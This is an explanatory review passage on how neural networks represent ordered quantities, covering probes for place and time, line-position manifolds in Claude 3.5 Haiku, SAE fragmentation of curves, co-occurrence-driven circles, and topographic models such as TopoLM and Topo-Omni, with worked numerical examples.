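The table gives results for the 70-billion-parameter model. R² is the share of the variation that the probe predicts on new names. Proximity error is the fraction of names whose predicted positions are closer to a given name's true position than that name's own predicted position is, so guessing scores 0.5. For the last column, the probe was trained with a whole country, state, borough, century, decade or year left out, then tested on it.

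| Names | R² | Proximity error | Error on a left-out block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the US | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The probe's predictions for places look like a world map when plotted, but the probe may have learned that layout in its own training rather than found it in the model. Suppose a model stores only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. A linear probe could learn to add 46° of latitude for France and 36° for Japan, and its predictions would be roughly right even though the model had no information about where France and Japan are.

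Gurnee and Tegmark raised this possibility and used the left-out blocks to test it. A probe that had only memorised countries would have to guess where a new one was. Their probe did worse on left-out countries but much better than guessing, and it tended to put them in the right direction relative to other places, though not at the right coordinates. They call this weak evidence, because features for larger regions could have the same effect.

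Much of the coarse map can be recovered without a language model. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) trained probes on static word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that occur near it. These probes could also roughly predict places and dates, but their median location error was about 2,900 to 3,500 km, and within a single country their predictions correlated with the true coordinates at 0.13 at most. Fine detail is therefore better evidence of a map than a recognisable outline of the continents. Llama-2's score of 0.864 within the US is promising, although information about which state each place is in would account for part of it.

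Gurnee and Tegmark also found individual neurons that track place or date and intervened on some of them, a first step towards showing that the model uses the map. The map does not seem to extend to layouts described in the prompt, such as "A is left of B". For these, An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, found a much weaker representation. In one Qwen model, R² for relative position peaked at 0.37 in the middle layers and then fell sharply, and the information had little influence on the final answer.

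### Position in a line of text

The most complete account of how a model represents an ordered quantity concerns the number of characters since the last line break. Much of the text that models learn from has lines of limited width. To predict where a line will end, a model has to track the current line's length, the maximum line length, and the length of the next word, although its input tokens don't include their lengths.

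In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. They replaced the line breaks in ordinary prose with new ones, at line widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, the model predicted the breaks well at every width.

They first found ten sparse features that respond to position in the line. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters, another from about 45 to 65, and features for later positions covered wider ranges. At most positions two were active at once, so their relative strengths indicated the position more precisely than either feature alone.

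They then averaged the residual stream after layer 2 for each of the 150 positions. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions accounted for 95% of their variation. A linear probe could predict position with an R² of 0.985. This is compatible with a twisting curve, because a curve can rise steadily in one direction while winding through several others, and the probe would detect only the rise.

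Gurnee and colleagues removed the curve's subspace at one early layer, which harmed predictions only where the next token was a line break. They also compared this with removing random subspaces of the same size, but that comparison is weaker evidence than the specificity of the damage, because a random subspace contains little information of any kind.

In the second test, lines were 50 characters long, the current line had reached 42 characters, and the next word was "aluminum." With its space and full stop, the word needs 10 characters, so it doesn't fit. The researchers subtracted the average activation for position 42 and added the average for another position. This changed whether the model broke the line, and changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to do this.

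### How the model compares position with width

An attention head compares a vector from the current token, the query, with a vector from each earlier token, the key. It takes information mainly from tokens where the dot product of the two is large. In this model, the token for a line break represents the width of the line it ended on a separate curve. Some heads rotate the two curves so that each position lines up with a slightly greater width.

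Two dimensions are enough to illustrate this. Put position c at an angle of 2c degrees and width w at 2w degrees, and let the head rotate positions forward by 5 characters, or 10°. The dot product is

cos(2° · (w − c − 5))

which is largest when exactly 5 characters remain. It equals 1 at position 45 in a 50-character line and also at position 75 in an 80-character line, so one head works for every width. If the model represented both quantities on a straight line, the dot product would be proportional to c · w. That gives 2,250 for position 45 and width 50, but 10,500 for position 70 and width 150, where 80 characters remain. No value of the product would mean "nearly full".

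A single head's output is not enough to determine how many characters remain. One head that Gurnee and colleagues examined gave similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. The model uses several heads with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs forms a two-dimensional curve on which each number of remaining characters has a distinct position.

Near the end of the network, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word vary along almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary ranked a place that needed a line break above one that didn't 91% of the time.

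The researchers also used the mechanism to predict an error. Some of the heads that attend to the previous line break also respond to "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" text drew these heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had moderate effects, and the most disruptive were mainly other symbols used in code.

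*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up study of openly available models, also found features that are each most active over a particular range of positions. How well a model predicted line breaks did not depend on its size alone.

### How SAEs divide a curve

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways an SAE can represent the curve or other shape formed by a continuous quantity. In capture, a small fixed set of features spans the whole shape. In shattering, each feature covers its own stretch. Dilution is a mixture of the two, in which many overlapping features cover the shape redundantly.

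The sparsity penalty favours splitting a shape into separate features. On the circle of days, Monday is at (1, 0) and Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78). Three features at 0°, 120° and 240° could produce every day, but Tuesday would need strengths of 1.07 and 0.90, a total of 1.98. A separate feature for Tuesday would need a strength of only 1. An SAE with enough features therefore lowers its loss by learning one for each day.

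Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and found dilution, meaning that rebuilding a shape took far more features than the shape had dimensions. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to a particular final digit, and so were active for every tenth year, while others carried information about the decade. Weekday features tended to respond mainly to a single day, so someone who examined them one at a time would find a Tuesday feature and a Friday feature, with no sign of a ring.

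Features that share a shape can be hard to reunite. Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of grouping them, including one that models which features are on or off together:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij·s_i·s_j + Σ h_i·s_i)

Here s_i is 1 if feature i is active and −1 if not, h_i reflects how often it is active, and J_ij measures the direct link between features i and j. The Tuesday and Friday features are rarely active together, so their J is strongly negative, which is as informative as a positive value. Grouping by J separated features for colours, days and temperatures well, but grouping by cosine similarity did not. The comparison used only three features for each quantity, but it suggests that the search by Engels and colleagues, which relied on cosine similarity, may have missed other shapes.

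Bhalla and colleagues also suggest that curved shapes help explain why SAEs trained from different starting points learn different features, since an SAE can divide the same curve in many ways. In the line-position study, though, dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve into very similar ranges. Gurnee and colleagues think the start of the line fixes the position of the first feature, which then determines the positions of the rest. A closed ring has no start, so its divisions might vary more.

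### Order from word counts

A circle of months might seem to require some understanding of the calendar. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show that counting which words occur together is enough. If P_ij is the probability that words i and j appear near each other, and P_i and P_j are their separate frequencies, their measure of association is

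M_ij = (P_ij − P_i·P_j) / (½·(P_ij + P_i·P_j))

They observed that M for two months depends mostly on how far apart the months are. They proved that simple word-embedding models, which learn only from such counts, must then place the months around a closed loop.

As a small example, suppose each of the four seasons has an association of 1 with itself, 0.5 with each neighbour and 0 with the opposite season. Subtracting the average, 0.5, leaves 0.5, 0 and −0.5. One set of points whose dot products have these values is spring at (0.71, 0), summer at (0, 0.71), autumn at (−0.71, 0) and winter at (0, −0.71). These points form a square with the seasons in the right order, although the calculation uses only the associations and makes no reference to the calendar.

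*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) did this with real counts from 17 million words of Wikipedia. The two main components of the 12-by-12 table for months formed a circle. The word "may" needed special treatment because it is usually a verb.

The same theory predicts rippled curves for years and explains why linear probes can recover dates and coordinates. Its predictions also matched the internal representations of a large language model. When Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months, the months still formed a circle in embeddings of moderate size. The use of many other words varies with the season, and their associations with each month are enough to restore the order.

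If word counts alone can produce a circle, finding one in a model is not evidence that the model computes with it. This would explain why GPT-2 has circles for days and months but fails at calendar arithmetic.

### What "ordered" means here

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the days were in order, without relying on a plot, by finding the shortest closed route through the average activations for the seven days. In every ring they fitted, this route visited the days in calendar order. Seven points allow 360 different closed routes, so a random arrangement would have a 1 in 360 chance of passing.

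A quantity is represented in order if nearby values have nearby representations. This order does not depend on how the units are numbered, and the same is true of the ring of curve detectors in InceptionV1.

Whether consecutive numbers lie close together depends on which part of the representation one examines. Suppose a model placed numbers on four circles of equal size, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, and had no straight line. The circle of period 100 would put 17 next to 18, but the circle of period 2 would put them on opposite sides. Across all four circles, the distance from 17 to 18 would be 2.40 times a circle's radius. The distance from 17 to 27 would be only 0.62 times the radius, because 17 and 27 share a last digit and so coincide on three of the circles. In GPT-J the circles with longer periods are larger, which brings consecutive numbers closer together relative to other pairs.

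## Networks trained to arrange their units on a map

Representations of days and numbers are ordered in activation space, but the units that represent them are still numbered arbitrarily. In a topographic network, the designer gives every unit a fixed position on a line or a sheet and trains the network so that nearby units respond similarly.

### From Kohonen's map to deep networks

The best-known early version is the self-organising map, which Teuvo Kohonen published in 1982. It is a grid of units, each with as many weights as the input has numbers. For every input x, the algorithm finds the unit whose weights are closest to x, then moves the weights of that unit and its neighbours on the grid towards x:

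w_j ← w_j + η·n_j·(x − w_j)

Here η is the step size, and n_j is 1 for the closest unit and falls towards 0 with distance on the grid. Suppose the closest unit has a weight of 2, its neighbour has a weight of 9, and the input is 1. With η = 0.5 and n = 0.5 for the neighbour, the weights become 1.5 and 7. The neighbour's weight has moved towards the input despite matching it badly, and many such steps leave adjacent units with similar weights.

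A self-organising map can also sort the units of a trained network. Deb, Deb and Murty (2024), in *TopoNets*, point out that this doesn't change the network's representations. The alternative is to train the network for the task and the layout together. Truong and Hasson (2026), in *Beyond topography*, trace this approach to Jacobs and Jordan, who in 1992 penalised strong connections between distant units in small networks and found that adjacent units developed similar preferences.

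Margalit, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization in Early and Higher Ventral Visual Cortex*, applied joint training to a deep image network. They used activations from a pretrained network to choose each unit's position, then kept the positions fixed while they trained the network on images and encouraged nearby units to respond alike. This similarity between neighbours stands in for short wiring, since cells that do related work need to exchange signals. The model reproduced features of the brain's maps in both early and later visual areas, whereas many earlier models covered only the later ones.

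According to *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks*, networks of this type reproduce the division between animate and inanimate things on the underside of the visual cortex, but not the layout on its outer side, which follows the actions that objects are used for.

### The spatial loss

Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, brought the method to language models. Their spatial loss for a layer is

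spatial loss = ½ · (1 − corr(r, d))

where r lists the correlation between the responses of each pair of units, and d lists how close the two units are. The total training loss is the usual error in predicting the next token plus a multiple of the spatial loss for each layer.

Take three units, A, B and C, at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and define closeness as 1/(1 + distance).

| Pair | Response correlation | Closeness in the order A, B, C | Closeness in the order A, C, B |
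|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| B and C | 0.8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A and C | 0.4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

In the first order, the two similar pairs are close and the dissimilar pair is far apart, so the correlation between the two lists is 1 and the loss is 0. Swapping B and C lowers the correlation to −0.5 and raises the loss to ½ · 1.5 = 0.75. The order C, B, A also gives a loss of 0, because a mirror image preserves all distances.

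The loss depends on the pattern of the correlations, not their size. If they were 0.04, 0.04 and 0.02, the first order would still have a loss of 0, although the units' responses would be almost uncorrelated. A low spatial loss therefore doesn't guarantee that neighbours respond nearly alike.

### Maps in language models, and how to measure them

TopoLM is about the size of the smallest GPT-2. Rathi and colleagues placed the 784 outputs of each attention and MLP layer on a 28-by-28 grid and calculated the loss within small, randomly chosen neighbourhoods. They shuffled the positions separately for each layer because otherwise the model lowered the loss by passing one spatial pattern up through all its layers.

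*Topoformer* (Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch, 2024) restricts the model's connections instead of using a spatial loss. An ordinary attention head pairs each query coordinate with one key coordinate, whereas a Topoformer pairs each key coordinate with a pool of neighbouring query coordinates. Each output of the attention layer also receives signals only from nearby units. The model has a single head per layer, because several heads would split the map into unrelated pieces.

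The usual measure of clustering on such maps is Moran's I:

I = (N/W) · Σ_ij w_ij·(x_i − x̄)·(x_j − x̄) / Σ_i (x_i − x̄)²

N is the number of units, x_i is the value at unit i (for example, how much it prefers verbs to nouns), and x̄ is the average value. The weight w_ij is 1 if units i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of these weights. For four units in a row with the values 1, 1, −1 and −1, I is (4/6)·(2/4) = 0.33. If the values alternate, I is −1. On a large map, I is near 0 for a random arrangement and close to 1 for broad patches of similar values.

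Rathi and colleagues mapped each unit's preference for verbs or nouns. They blurred the activations before measuring preferences, to imitate a brain scanner, which averages over many cells at each point.

| Model | Moran's I | After blurring |
|---|---|---|
| TopoLM | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Same model without the spatial loss | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Topoformer | 0.66 | 0.85 |

The equivalent map from human brain scans scored 0.96. But blurring alone raised the score of the model without a map from 0.11 to 0.60, so blurring can account for most of a high score on blurred data.

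Topoformer scored higher than TopoLM, yet only about 11% of its units had a statistically significant preference for verbs or nouns, and none did with a second set of words. Neighbouring units with correlated responses also share chance fluctuations, so even a map of pure noise will look smooth. When Rathi and colleagues counted only patches of significant units, TopoLM scored 0.52 and Topoformer −0.51. Shuffling the "verb" and "noun" labels would show how smooth a map can look by chance.

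A comparison within TopoLM avoids this difficulty because the layout is the same in both conditions. The verb and noun map scored 0.80 for concrete words such as "knit" and "goose", but 0.23 for abstract ones such as "heal" and "clue". An earlier brain study also found separate responses to verbs and nouns only when the words were concrete.

### Topo-Omni: one sheet for a whole model

Most topographic models give each layer a separate map. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (June 2026), AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues put a whole model on one sheet. They built this model, Topo-Omni, from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which takes in video, sound and text. The 32 vision layers and 32 audio layers lie side by side on the sheet, with the 36 language layers above them.

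After each layer, a square matrix W turns the layer's output h into values on the sheet, and its pseudo-inverse W⁺ turns them back:

s = W·h, h′ = W⁺·s

If W has an inverse, h′ equals h whatever its values. Training can therefore improve the layout by changing W alone, without affecting what the network computes. Each unit on the sheet is a weighted combination of residual stream coordinates, so the sheet displays directions in activation space, not the original model's units.

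AlKhamissi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 4,364 videos, with captions that the original model had written. Matching these captions kept the model close to its original behaviour while the spatial loss rearranged the sheet. The spatial loss defined closeness in the same way as in the example above. The training used no brain data or category labels.

They then used functional localisers from brain research to search for clusters, and checked the clusters on separate stimuli. The table gives the results for the vision layers. d′ is the difference between two average responses divided by their typical spread. The last column compares the cluster's average responses to ten kinds of stimulus with those of the corresponding area in the human brain.

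| Preferred stimulus | d′ | Correlation with the human area |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| Objects | 0.14 | 0.89 |
| Scenes | 0.21 | 0.63 (not significant) |
| Written words | 0.19 | 0.61 (not significant) |
| Bodies | 0.21 | 0.38 (not significant) |

These preferences are real but weak. If responses follow bell curves of equal width, a d′ of 0.36 means that a face produces a stronger response than something else about 60% of the time. The audio layers had clusters for speech and for human voices. The language layers had a much more selective cluster that responded more to sentences than to non-words (d′ = 1.39), a cluster for arithmetic (0.54) and a weak one for reasoning about beliefs (0.15).

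Parts of the sheet also formed maps of simpler properties. When AlKhamissi and colleagues showed rotating wedges and shrinking rings to the model, neighbouring vision units tended to prefer neighbouring positions in the picture. When they played it pure tones from 100 to 7,000 Hz, neighbouring audio units tended to prefer similar frequencies. The researchers blurred the model's activations before measuring its visual preferences, which accounts for some of the visual map's smoothness.

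The model's maps lacked several features of the brain's maps. They had no clear pinwheels, points in the visual cortex around which cells' preferences are arranged like the spokes of a wheel. Later vision layers did not shift towards the edge of the visual field. The audio layers had local patches of similar frequencies, but no single progression from low to high like the one in the human auditory cortex. AlKhamissi and colleagues suspect that the visual features are missing because their model lacks the anatomical landmarks that guide brain development.

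### The same model without the spatial loss

The most informative experiment repeated the fine-tuning on the same videos with the spatial loss switched off. This control model had about as many selective units as Topo-Omni, with preferences about as strong, but they formed no pattern on the sheet. Topo-Omni's clustering score was higher for every localiser, though the difference was much smaller for language, arithmetic and beliefs than for sights and sounds, where it was large. AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute the smaller difference to their training data, which was video and sound, whereas the language, arithmetic and belief tests used text.

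The spatial loss therefore created the layout but not the selectivity, which was already in the original model. Unit responses in the two models also resembled those of human brain areas to a similar degree, with average rank correlations of 0.51 for Topo-Omni and 0.49 for the control.

This makes a face patch in such a model less surprising. Units that prefer faces tend to be active on the same pictures, so their responses are correlated and the loss moves them together. Truong and Hasson make a related objection to losses that also require distant units to differ. They argue that such losses build clusters in, so the clusters should not be described as emerging by themselves. Topo-Omni applies its loss only within neighbourhoods, but there it also favours similarity that falls with distance. The loss does not specify which properties will have a cluster, which depends on what the original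 model represents.

### Driving and suppressing clusters

To test whether the clusters affect behaviour, AlKhamissi and colleagues calculated the difference between the units' average activations for one category and for all the others. They added this difference to a cluster to drive it and subtracted it to suppress it. Suppressing the 10% of vision units most selective for faces reduced face identification almost to zero, while the model still recognised most bodies, scenes and objects. Suppressing the clusters for those other categories had little effect on face identification. When the researchers drove 15% of the face-selective units, the model reported a face in nearly every picture. Driving the other clusters had much weaker effects.

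The face units are therefore specifically involved in recognising faces, although suppressing units this way, like zeroing them, can push them to values they never take in normal use.

But the experiment does not show that the layout matters. The researchers chose the units by their selectivity, and they acknowledge that one can do the same in a model without a map, as with the language localiser. Suppressing the control model's face units, which are equally selective but scattered, would test whether being close together makes a difference.

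AlKhamissi and colleagues also used the model to look for unknown areas in the human brain. They grouped two-second video segments by content and chose groups to which the sheet responded distinctively. They then compared 83 people's brain scans during each chosen group with their scans during the other segments. Two groups, animals and natural landscapes, produced activity in the prefrontal cortex that the researchers had not seen described before. But all 135 animal segments came from one film and all 105 landscape segments from another, about mountain biking, so the activity could reflect the music, the pace or anything else that set those films apart. The layout of the sheet also had no effect on which groups were chosen, because the score was a median over all units, which doesn't depend on their positions.

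### Constraints on weights and on activations

A designer can train neighbouring units to have similar incoming weights instead of similar activations. Deb and colleagues arrange each unit's incoming weights on a sheet, blur the sheet, and train the network to keep the original close to the blurred version. They report that this lowered an image classifier's accuracy by 3% from its baseline, compared with 6% for Margalit and colleagues' method.

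Truong and Hasson compared the two kinds of constraint. They added a 16-by-16 grid of units near the end of ResNet34, a pretrained image classifier, and fine-tuned the whole network on 100 categories. One version penalised differences between neighbouring units' weights, and another penalised low correlations between their activations. They tried each penalty at a weak and a strong setting.

| | No constraint | Activations | Weights |
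|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89.2% | 88.9 to 89.0% | 89.3% |
| Moran's I | about 0 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.40 to 0.72 |
| Effective dimensionality | 52.9 | 1.0 | 21.2 to 38.1 |

Effective dimensionality estimates how many independent directions the activations vary in. If e_i is the variance along the i-th principal component, it is

(Σ e_i)² / Σ e_i²

The participation ratio, which is the square of the summed variances divided by the sum of their squares, is 2 for two components with variances of 4 and 4, but only 1.03 for variances of 7.9 and 0.1. The constraint on activations led nearly all units to rise and fall together from one picture to the next, however far apart they were on the grid. This satisfies a loss that depends only on neighbouring units, since such a loss doesn't require distant units to differ. The spatial loss in TopoLM and Topo-Omni does not have this particular weakness.

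The network's accuracy was almost normal, even though an effective dimensionality of 1.0 would suggest that it could barely tell pictures apart. When Truong and Hasson rescaled every picture's activations to the same overall length, the effective dimensionality rose to between 44 and 49. A change in strength shared across the units had hidden information that was still there. The constraint on weights reduced dimensionality even after rescaling, so it did compress the representation.

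The constraint on weights also made the network more robust to noise in its final layer of weights, but the constraint on activations did not. The networks with a map handled most types of image noise better than the ordinary network. The exception was noise that turns random pixels black or white, where the ordinary network did best at four of the five levels tested.

### What a map costs and what it adds

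The next table compares language and multimodal models with controls that had no map.

| Model | Test | With map | Without map |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopoLM | Grammar (BLiMP) | 71% | 76% |
| TopoLM | Language understanding (GLUE) | 68% | 65% |
| TopoLM | Prediction of brain responses | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Topoformer | Language understanding (GLUE) | 75.3% | 76.9% |
| Topo-Omni | Questions about images and sounds | 43.8% | 43.7% |

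TopoLM was also slightly worse at predicting text. The typical probability it gave to the correct token was about 10% lower. Topo-Omni shows no measurable loss, but its design makes that likely. The matrix W can rearrange the sheet without changing the computation, and the captions keep the model close to its earlier behaviour. Its result is therefore weaker evidence about networks that learn a task and a map together from the start.

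Arranging a network's units on a map does not seem to help it predict brain responses. Topo-Omni and its control were statistically indistinguishable in 11 of 12 visual areas, and the control scored 0.004 higher in the twelfth. Deb and colleagues report a higher score for their networks than for the model of Margalit and colleagues (0.60 against 0.54), but only their networks were trained with category labels, so the map may not be the reason for the difference.

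Compression is a more promising use. If neighbouring units have similar weights, one averaged set can replace several. Deb and colleagues shrank the mapped layers of a small language model by 80%, which reduced the whole model from 125.6 to 102.3 million weights. Models with strong maps kept most of their performance.

### Easier to interpret, or only easier to draw

Binhuraib and colleagues argue that spatial organisation is one reason brains are easier to interpret than artificial networks, and they hope that maps will make language models easier to interpret too. Their maps had clear patches for broad differences in meaning, such as animate versus inanimate, but only weak ones for grammar.

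A map would help interpretation if researchers could infer what a unit's neighbours do from what that unit does. They can get the same help from an ordinary network by calculating which units respond most similarly. The map stores some of those similarities in advance, but a flat grid cannot store them all, because each unit has at most eight immediate neighbours and may resemble many more units in different ways. A fair test would compare predictions of each unit's function from its neighbours on the map with predictions from its most similar units in a network without a map.

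To identify what a patch responds to, researchers still have to compare responses to two sets of stimuli, and this comparison yielded similar numbers of selective units in Topo-Omni's control, which has no map. Pictures of the sheet can also exaggerate its order. AlKhamissi and colleagues blurred the maps they displayed twice as widely as the ones they used to measure clustering. So far, there is better evidence that the map makes Topo-Omni easier to visualise than that it makes the network easier to interpret.

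The position of units matters when a network is used to study something spatial, such as electrical stimulation of the brain. An electrode stimulates the cells near it, so a model without positions cannot represent which cells are affected together. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) matched sites in a topographic network to electrodes implanted in monkeys' visual cortex and used the network to guide stimulation.

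### Orders of importance and frequency

Designers can also order units along a single line without requiring neighbouring units to respond alike. In nested dropout, which Oren Rippel, Michael Gelbart and Ryan Adams introduced in 2014, training picks a random cut-off for each example and sets every unit after it to zero. The first unit is always present and the last one rarely is, so the network learns to put the most useful information in the earliest units.

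Suppose two units each store one property of an image, and losing one property adds 9 to the error while losing the other adds 1. If training drops the second unit half the time and keeps both units otherwise, the average added error is 0.5 when the first unit stores the more important property and 4.5 when the second unit does. Exchanging the units therefore changes the loss, as it does on a map.

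Matryoshka methods, named after Russian nesting dolls, use fixed cut-offs instead. For example, training might require the first 64 numbers of a vector to work on their own, as well as the first 128 and all 256. A user can later keep only the first 64 or 128 to save space. Training orders only the blocks between cut-offs, so the units within a block can still be renumbered freely. Some researchers train sparse autoencoders this way to encourage general features in the first block and more specific ones in later blocks.

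Rotary position encoding, which many language models use to represent word order, imposes an order of frequency. It groups the d coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates pair i, counting from 0, by an angle that depends on the token's position p:

angle = p · 10,000^(−2i/d)

In rotary position encoding with 128 coordinates, the first pair of coordinates completes a turn about every 6 tokens and the last about every 54,000. In a standard attention head without this encoding, renumbering the coordinates of the queries and keys in the same way leaves the output unchanged. With the encoding, swapping a fast pair with a slow one changes the output. A pair's number therefore indicates the range of distances over which it can distinguish positions, but not which feature it carries.
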